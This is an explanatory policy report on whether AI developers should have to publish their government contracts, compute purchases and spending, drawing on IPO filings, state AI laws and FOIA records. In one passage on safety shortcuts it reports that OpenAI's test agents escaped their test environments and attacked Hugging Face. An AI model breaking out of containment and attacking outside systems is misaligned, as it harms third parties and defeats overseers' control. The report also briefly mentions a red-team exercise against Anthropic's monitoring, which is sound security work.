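# Public disclosure of AI developers' government contracts and compute purchases

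## What would be disclosed, to whom, and how it might deter

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train large general-purpose AI models. They spend heavily on compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) used to train, study and run those models. In 2025, all four agreed to build prototypes for the United States Department of Defense. Outsiders see only part of this business. A mandate (a legal duty with a penalty for ignoring it) could require developers to publish their government contracts, compute purchases and spending. The hope is that public scrutiny would lead them to take fewer safety risks and mislead people less often. That depends on what they would publish, who would read it, and what the readers could do about it.

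### What a mandate could cover

Disclosure of a government contract can cover its existence, its value or its terms. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon is worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms bear most on safety, because they settle what the customer may do with a model and how the developer must adapt it. Disclosing only a contract's existence and value would not reveal restrictions like those Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering, described in March 2026. According to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*, he described dozens of restrictions in agreements covering military commands, including a bar on planning operations that might lead to explosions.

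For compute purchases, the relevant facts are amounts, suppliers and dates. Many purchases are compute commitments, contracts that oblige the developer to pay for future capacity, often even if it goes unused. Commitments reveal something about a developer's plans well ahead of time, and they are also a financial risk. In a 2026 filing cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its needs may change and leave it with infrastructure poorly suited to them.

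Spending is the widest category, since it covers wages, security and outside testing as well as chips. The most relevant part here is compute allocation, or how a developer divides its compute between training, research, safety work and serving customers. Gan's economic model starts by assuming a split of 50 percent for research that makes models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. No developer has to publish its real split. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes a finer breakdown for investors, with quarterly compute spending on each stage of training, on safety work and on inference (running finished models to answer requests).

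Developers could probably report how they divide compute among uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates the feasibility of tracking this as moderate to high, since companies are likely to monitor it closely for cost and planning, and identifies sorting the uses into categories as the main difficulty. That difficulty makes allocations harder to verify than purchases. An auditor can check a purchase by comparing the supplier's invoice with the developer's books, but an allocation rests on the developer's own labels. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and Gan points out that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, partly because safety research can advance capabilities.

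### Who would see it

Public disclosure makes information available for anyone to read, while confidential reporting gives it to a government body that does not publish it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 and in force since January 2026, uses both. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to send a state office a summary, every three months, of the risks from their internal use of models. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations under the Act, none of which concerns contracts, compute purchases or spending. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division for compute allocation, with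 summary figures made public and the detail given to regulators or to outside parties bound by confidentiality agreements.

Who can act on a disclosure depends on who receives it. A regulator with a confidential report can ask follow-up questions and seek penalties, but if it does nothing, outsiders probably won't know. Public disclosure reaches everyone, though some readers can do much more with it than others. Investors can withhold money and customers can leave. Journalists can compare a figure with an earlier promise and report any mismatch to the public, who can mostly respond by complaining, voting or choosing another product. Employees may be best placed to interpret a figure because they know what it should look like, and they can object or resign, but their objections don't always have much effect. In 2026, 950 Google employees signed a letter urging the company to demand safeguards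 in its Pentagon agreement like those Anthropic had sought, and Google went ahead anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *Google is the third tech giant to sign a Pentagon deal*.

Rivals can also read public disclosures, and their reaction may undermine the rule's purpose. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer who sees a competitor move compute into internal research could feel compelled to speed up its own research. Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for the loss a firm suffers when rivals, suppliers or customers use what it has disclosed.

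### Shortcuts and misconduct

A mandate might deter two different things. The first is unsafe shortcuts, which save time or money but raise the risk of serious harm. The clearest example is shortened testing. OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the later o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which draws on a Financial Times report. In a later case, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing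 AI models. The company says that it takes such concerns seriously and has slowed some development.

Cuts to safety staff are harder to pin down. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denies disbanding the team, that senior staff in existing teams now do the work, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. A published headcount would probably have shown no change.

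Developers can also use a model internally before they have tested it properly. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that internal safeguards are often missing. Gioino (2026) adds in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI acknowledged deliberately leaving safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

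The last example is weakened refusals for a single customer. The Intercept, a news site, sued for Pentagon records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request government records and sue for them. The files included a contract document with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's models, meaning they would rarely turn down a military user. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. Biddle reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the executed contract, then told the site hours later to disregard the confirmation. A developer that did accept such a clause would gain revenue more than time, but as in the earlier examples, it would be accepting a greater risk of harm in exchange for money now.

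The other target is misconduct, meaning dishonesty or self-dealing, whether or not it endangers anyone. One form is breaking a public promise. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on keeping superintelligent AI under control. If a developer made such a pledge and quietly used the chips for something else, outsiders would need allocation figures to find out. Another form is a hidden conflict of interest, such as an official negotiating a contract with a developer whose shares he secretly owns.

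Publishing contract terms may expose misleading statements better than it exposes other kinds of misconduct. OpenAI says its models cannot be used for mass domestic surveillance under its Pentagon deal, but the writer Mike Masnick argues that the deal allows it. OpenAI has not published the full contract, as TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* notes, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute by reading it.

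### How publication could change behaviour

Deterrence means making a firm avoid an act because it expects someone to find out and expects to pay for it. For a disclosure rule to deter, four things have to happen:

1. The developer publishes a figure or a document.
2. A reader can see from it that something is wrong.
3. That reader can impose a cost on the developer.
4. The developer foresees this and acts differently.

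In *From Food to Finance*, Fung, Graham and colleagues (2005) studied 15 American disclosure systems and describe the successful ones as a cycle in which users react to new facts and disclosers then adjust. Their simplest example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the front window since 1997. Diners need no expertise to read the grade and can go to another restaurant, and managers know this. Research suggests that hygiene improved and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

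A developer's quarterly chip bill is a much worse signal. Few people could say what a safe bill looks like, so the second step may fail. Readers understood the Google letter well enough, but the third step failed. The fourth step can also fail, because a firm may respond by examining itself less closely. Charnock and colleagues note this danger for rules on internal governance, because a developer that must publish unfavourable findings has a reason not to make them.

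The economics of law enforcement gives the fourth step a precise form. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, put the problem into formal terms, and Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the standard version, in which a person commits a harmful act if the gain exceeds the probability of detection times the fine. They count as a gain the money saved by skipping a precaution, which is just what a shortcut is. So a shortcut pays when

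G > p × L,

where G is the gain from the shortcut, p is the chance that someone catches it, and L is what the developer loses in that event. L is broader here than a fine. It includes lost customers and contracts, dearer capital and the departure of staff.

Suppose that skipping a round of tests gains a developer $50 million and that exposure would cost it $400 million. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is $20 million (0.05 × $400 million), so skipping the tests gains the developer $30 million on average. If disclosure raises the chance to 20%, the expected loss is $80 million, and skipping the tests loses $30 million on average. Skipping the tests becomes unprofitable once the chance of exposure exceeds 12.5% (50/400). If the chance stayed at 5%, exposure would have to cost more than $1 billion to have the same effect.

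The chance of exposure is itself the product of several probabilities. Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, describe the probability of a legal sanction this way, with one probability for each actor who has to do something. They also show that people do not respond to all of these probabilities alike, so the product is only a rough guide to behaviour. If evidence of the skipped tests becomes public half the time, a reader recognises it in 40% of those cases, and the reader gets the developer penalised in a quarter of the cases where it is recognised, the overall probability is 5%, as in the example. A mandate that made publication certain would double this to 10%, but the expected loss would be only 40, and the shortcut would still be profitable. To reach 20%, readers would also have to recognise the problem 80% of the time. These numbers are invented,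 but with any others, publication alone may still do little if readers cannot interpret what is published.

A developer's possible losses are limited in two ways. First, a company cannot lose more than it owns, and Polinsky and Shavell show that penalties deter too little when the harm exceeds the offender's wealth, as it could well do in a serious AI accident. Second, a developer can break the disclosure mandate itself. SB 53 carries civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for offences such as failing to publish a required document, so a developer that stood to gain $50 million might find it cheaper to leave out the revealing figure.

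Disclosure could deter faults or help to find and correct them afterwards. Correction doesn't require a threat. For example, David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which the company could then repair. But correction requires detailed, recent information. The Pentagon document with the refusal clause belongs to a contract version the parties agreed to on February 6, 2026, and the public learned of it in September. Seven months is late for correcting anything, though a developer that expects eventual publication may still hesitate before signing.

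Only prevention works against irreversible harms. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks and resigned in 2026, criticised the company for releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He argued that advanced AI needs precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

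### Three positions on a mandate

Supporters of publication want the law to require developers to publish their government contracts, compute purchases and spending, because outsiders cannot punish conduct they don't know about. Others would have developers report these figures confidentially to a regulator, or publish their safety practices instead, because they think test results, risk plans and incident reports bear more directly on danger than money does. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, takes the safety-practices approach (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). So does a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Opponents argue that publishing contracts and spending would harm firms and competition more than it could improve safety,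 mainly because of what rivals would learn.

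## What is already public about developers' compute and spending

The fullest compute figures that any AI developer has had to publish are in filings required for selling shares to the public. In the United States, a company must first publish an S-1, a registration document that covers its finances, main contracts and risks, and file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Two AI developers did so in 2026, SpaceX (the rocket company that now owns xAI) in May and Anthropic in October. A developer that doesn't plan to list its shares does not have to publish this information, even if its models are equally dangerous.

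### What SpaceX's filing revealed

SpaceX, the supplier in one of Anthropic's largest compute deals, disclosed the price in a passage of its S-1 quoted by Willison (2026). In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in two groups of data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. It paid less in May and June while the capacity came online, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. At the full rate, three years would cost about $45 billion. SpaceX made the deal public in the month it was signed, before Anthropic had submitted even a draft S-1 of its own.

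Other suppliers' filings are less specific. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, told investors that an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) concludes that this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

SpaceX also removed a cost figure from its IPO filing before publishing it. An earlier draft, which the data firm PitchBook reviewed, gave the cost of building the first two Colossus II clusters as $2.7 million per megawatt of power capacity, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* uses this figure and Anthropic's monthly payments to calculate that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. But it also gives a payback of 2.2 months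 if the cost were double, which implies slightly more than a month at the stated cost. The $2.7 million figure also looks too low to include the chips, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so the true payback is probably much longer. A rival or a customer negotiating a price could still have used the figure, which may be why SpaceX removed it.

The published version contains less about xAI's own spending. According to Morningstar, SpaceX's AI business used $14 billion more cash than it generated in 2025.

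### Anthropic's spending on compute

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft S-1 on June 1, 2026. The SEC allows confidential drafts, but AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. Anthropic published the S-1 on October 26 and filed an amended version on November 2.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Its amended filing added the third quarter, when it spent more than in the previous six months. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment-research firm, puts third-quarter spending at $9.86 billion. That is consistent with Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which cites the amended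 filing for an increase of $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over nine months. Part of the increase came from $5 billion of short-term capacity, which Anthropic bought at higher prices when demand exceeded what it had under contract.

Anthropic does not publish how it divides its compute, but outsiders can work out part of it from the company's accounts. Companies report the cost of serving customers separately, and Anthropic's was $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracted this amount, and at most $640 million for free users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from total compute spending. That left at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

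By this calculation, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. Gan's model, which assigns 45 percent to customers, would have been about right for early 2025 but well off by 2026. The $5.93 billion includes safety research, but the filing doesn't list it separately, so these accounts don't show whether Anthropic spends Gan's assumed 5 percent on safety, or half or twice that.

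### Anthropic's compute commitments

Future obligations are far larger than current spending. In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" of it for compute and infrastructure. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that about $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due from 2031 to 2045. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, roughly a seventh of those commitments.

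The total in Anthropic's prospectus includes about $213.8 billion that the company may not end up paying, because it is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions not yet met, such as financing or regulatory approval. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount, which are not in the total. The total grew to $900.9 billion in a later version of the prospectus, according to Mint (2026).

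The October filing also named the main suppliers and described the terms on which Anthropic could leave. The table is based on the account in Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some capacity online in 2026 | No, except on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
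| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
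| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | In part, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed commitment | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |
| Google and other suppliers of Google-designed chips | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |

The exit terms matter as much as the amounts. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it can cancel most of the SpaceX deal with three months' notice. The SpaceX and Google totals alone would make the two obligations look similar.

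The largest item, Anthropic's biggest contract, is a set of leases, so a mandate that covered only purchases would have missed it. Third parties provide some of the money behind such leases. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom backing the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's reported minimum purchase commitments, $265.6 billion at the end of June, exclude equipment leases like Broadcom's.

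The figures also go out of date quickly. In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners, about 80 percent of it non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, CNA's copy of the Reuters report, lists $31.4 billion for Microsoft and up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX. By late October those figures were $44.9 billion and $120.5 billion. The SpaceX deal, worth $1.25 billion a month in May, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. An annual report on compute commitments could be badly out of date within a few months.

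### What Anthropic left blank

The public filing of October 26 omitted third-quarter revenue, the total for compute commitments, and every figure in the table of contractual obligations. An analysis in National Law Review (2026) compared the filing with the earlier drafts and found that the table was also blank in the first draft, submitted on June 1, and in five confidential amendments. Anthropic filled in the table on November 2, five months after the first draft and 16 days before it set the share price.

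The revenue is probably missing because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that Anthropic could have finished its accounts to the required standard in that time. The rules would also have required an update, since the June accounts would have become too old to use on November 13, according to National Law Review. It is less clear why Anthropic left the obligations table blank, because it could have used figures for an earlier date. National Law Review found that the table's categories changed between drafts, from kinds of asset to the accounting distinction between operating and finance leases, which suggests that the company was still deciding how to present its contracts. It was also still signing new contracts, which added about $245 billion in minimums after the end of June by Tom's Hardware's count.

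The total missing from Anthropic's IPO filing was a placeholder that the rules required the company to complete before selling shares, although IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) calls it "redacted". On November 2, Anthropic still had to fill in the price range, the number of shares on offer and its latest revenue run-rate.

In the week before Anthropic disclosed a total, Tom's Hardware added up the contracts the company had described and got $782 billion to $807 billion, and the financial site MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. Both figures are close to the $895.4 billion that Anthropic then disclosed, but partly by luck. The Tom's Hardware sum includes the AMD deal and the future Google-designed chips, while Anthropic's total leaves out arrangements without fixed amounts. Without those two, the named contracts come to about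 $637 billion, which is some $258 billion, or more than a quarter, below Anthropic's total. Deals that the October filing mentioned without describing probably account for much of the gap, along with contracts that grew or began after that filing.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated November 17. The company priced its shares at $83 the next day, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, opening at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter, so its compute spending will stay public while it remains listed.

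### Developers whose figures remain private

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had taken the first step towards the same disclosure by submitting a confidential S-1, but it has since stopped. It added that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reports that its chief executive called this an ill-advised moment to go public. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026), his reason is that the company has to concentrate on safety and alignment. If so, a decision made for safety reasons has also delayed when OpenAI must publish its compute contracts.

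Outsiders' knowledge of OpenAI's accounts comes from a leak. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited results for 2025 became public through the writer Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. No law required OpenAI to release these figures, and outsiders can't count on a leak for 2026.

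A stock market listing reveals most about a company's AI work when the company does little else. Google and Meta have been listed for years and publish detailed accounts, but these reveal less about their AI work than Anthropic's accounts do about its own. Each parent company reports on a whole business in which AI development shares chips with advertising, search or cloud rental. Readers can see what Google spends on data centres, for example, but not how much of that capacity its AI developer, Google DeepMind, uses.

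### What AI-specific law makes public

AI-specific laws require different disclosures. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Besides the plan for managing catastrophic risks, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model of this size. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

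Readers can infer from the size threshold that a covered model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but the developer doesn't have to disclose how many more, what they cost or who supplied the chips. A developer may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the nature of each redaction and the reasons for it, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If lawmakers required the report to include compute purchases, a developer could still try to withhold them as trade secrets.

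New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The version the legislature first passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training, without requiring them to disclose that spending publicly. Later amendments replaced that test with the same revenue threshold as California's. In Congress, the House bill H.R. 8094 is still pending, so it makes nothing public yet. The European Union asks developers to document their training compute, but for regulators rather than the public.

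Securities law and SB 53 barely overlap. Anthropic's S-1 discloses what it owes Amazon in 2036, and its SB 53 documents describe how it assesses catastrophic risk. Neither law requires the company to state how much compute it uses for those assessments.

### What developers disclose by choice

The best measure of voluntary disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched in 2023. They wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a developer builds a model, what the model is like and how people use it, and gave each developer a point for every indicator its public information satisfied. Seven of the original indicators concerned compute, including the amount used in training, the hardware, its owner and the energy consumed, but none covered the cost of compute.

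The average score was 37 out of 100 for ten developers in 2023, 58 for fourteen developers in 2024, and 40 for thirteen in 2025. Much of the rise came from a change in method. For the second edition, the researchers asked developers to submit reports on themselves, and many disclosed facts they had never published before. The fall is also partly due to method, because the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The three averages are therefore not strictly comparable. Even so, developers were free to disclose less in 2025 than they had in 2024, which a legal duty would have prevented.

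In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers satisfied only 17 percent of the compute indicators on average, and in 2025 the researchers still listed training compute among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. They also found that the developers thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it. Overall scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney. The large American developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. If they are right, publicity alone will not get developers to disclose figures they prefer to keep private.

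### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers can also estimate compute without developers' help. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, is the most systematic attempt. It estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025, converting different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
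|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI unit (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's own figures for the electrical power of its compute, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed such figures over time. Epoch AI then uses Nvidia's sales in each period to work out which chips that power was running. As a check, it made a second estimate from press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending. For the end of 2025 the two estimates are close, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million. For the end of 2024 the spending method gives about 506,000, nearly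 a third more than the power method's 384,000.

For Anthropic's compute, Epoch AI had to rely on a figure from OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that later leaked that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, yet press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending for the year at only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several possible reasons, including cheaper chips and growth concentrated late in the year, but cannot tell which is right. The memo shows that rivals already estimate each other's compute and use the estimates to raise money.

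Anthropic's prospectus offers a rare chance to check such estimates against official numbers. Epoch AI used a press figure of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's cloud compute in 2025 and allowed for an error of 20 percent either way. The prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. If the two categories are comparable, the press figure was about 7 percent too low, well within Epoch AI's margin.

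Other estimates have been much less accurate. Epoch AI once inferred from the data centres Amazon had built for Anthropic that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. Amazon's own count, published in 2026, led Epoch AI to cut the estimate to about 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The original estimate was almost 80 percent too high.

Outsiders can often estimate a developer's total compute to within about 30 to 60 percent, and do better when the developer or a supplier has published something to start from. It is much harder to estimate how the developer divides that compute, because outsiders can't tell from power lines and chip sales what a chip is doing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. That estimate is based on press reports of OpenAI's spending, and OpenAI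 has published no accounts that anyone could use to check it.

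## What is already public about developers' government contracts

Some of a developer's government business becomes public even if the company is not listed on a stock market, because federal agencies have to report whom they pay and how much. They rarely have to publish the contract terms.

### How a federal contract becomes public

A US agency normally advertises a contract on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, and posts a notice there when it picks a winner. The Pentagon also publishes a daily list of its awards worth several million dollars or more. The contracting officer then enters the award in a federal procurement database, which supplies USAspending.gov, a public site that Congress ordered in 2006. Pentagon entries become public about 90 days late, so that adversaries cannot follow military buying as it happens.

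A public contract entry gives the agency, the company, the dates, the money and the purpose, which may be only a few words long. HigherGov, a company that republishes these entries, lists a one-year, $3.5 million agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command from October 2025, described only as "AI platform training". That could mean teaching staff to use ChatGPT or training a model for the command. The entry's product code is in the government's education category, which suggests staff training, but only readers who know the codes would see this. The contract itself, including its deliverables (what the company must hand over) and any limits on use, stays in the agency's files.

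An agency may also announce a ceiling, the most it could pay over the life of an agreement, while legally committing far less at the start. When OpenAI won a Pentagon agreement with a $200 million ceiling in June 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the government had committed just under $2 million. HigherGov's copy of the federal entry lists the possible total as $1,999,999, about one percent of the announced ceiling. By the end of March 2026, officials had extended the agreement by a year and raised its recorded value by one dollar. OpenAI had agreed a month earlier to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, so either the entry leaves out any payment for that work or the Pentagon had not yet committed one.

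Some prices reveal little even when exact. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Nobody can tell from that price what the agencies use ChatGPT for, or what OpenAI expects to charge them later.

### Agreements outside the ordinary rules

An ordinary federal contract uses standard public clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, so a specialist can guess much of its text from the contract type. The Pentagon's 2025 deals with AI developers were other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most of those rules. The two sides negotiate the terms, so outsiders have no standard text to go by. Congress allowed these agreements so that technology companies put off by procurement law would work for the military, often on prototypes.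 If a prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without a new competition, so a small agreement can lead to a much larger one.

Auditors have found the Pentagon's data on these agreements unreliable. Its inspector general reported in 2021 that the department could not accurately track projects awarded through consortia, which are groups of companies run by an intermediary. Officials often recorded the money under the consortium's name, so the records did not show which member did the work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has criticised the lack of good data on how often prototypes lead to production.

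The AI developers signed directly with the Pentagon rather than through a consortium, but the notices of their awards still reveal very little. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced all four awards together in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the Pentagon did not specify which missions they would support. The notice for Anthropic, as HigherGov reproduces it, describes the work as prototypes for national security challenges "in across warfighting and enterprise domains". The notice in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) has the same wording, including the error "in across".

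xAI's award is harder to find. The notice in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) names a company called AIQ Phase LLC. This is almost certainly xAI's agreement, since the four have consecutive numbers and the other three belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anyone who searched the records for "xAI" could have missed it.

Even less is public about classified work. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) explain that Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. The military also keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023. Toh and Ayoub conclude that the public sees only part of what the military buys.

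### What a FOIA request can obtain

People can use the Freedom of Information Act to request contract text that the databases leave out. The agency must release the contract except for the parts that fall under one of nine exemptions. The important exemptions for AI contracts protect classified information, drafts and other internal deliberations, and confidential business information.

The Supreme Court widened the business exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received from food stamps. For decades, courts had allowed agencies to withhold such information mainly when its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that test. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private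 and the government has promised to keep it private. The Court did not decide whether that promise is necessary.

To keep a clause secret, a developer no longer has to show that rivals would gain from reading it, only that the company normally keeps such clauses private. A secretive company can pass this test more easily than an open one. The law still gives requesters some protection. Since 2016 it has required agencies to foresee some harm from release before withholding a record, though courts disagree about how much this adds. The exemption also covers only information that the agency obtained from outside the government, so clauses that Pentagon officials wrote themselves are harder to withhold.

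For other transaction agreements, a separate statute also lets the Pentagon withhold for five years the proposals, business plans and technical information that companies submitted in confidence to win them. A proposal submitted in 2025 could stay secret until the model it described was several generations out of date.

### What The Intercept's lawsuit produced

The Intercept sued for the AI contracts with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026, more than a year after the developers signed, it published its findings from over 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes obligations that the award notices did not reveal. All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. The Pentagon may brief the developers on military missions and threats and give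 them data for testing models. The developers brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and on what future models may do.

The developers also agreed to hold "risk forecasting" exercises to predict the dangers of their next models for the Pentagon. The contracts thus create a limited form of confidential reporting without any AI law, but the reports go to a customer with a strong interest in getting the models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told the site that companies reporting on their own products have a conflict of interest. The public knows about the exercises but has not seen any of the forecasts.

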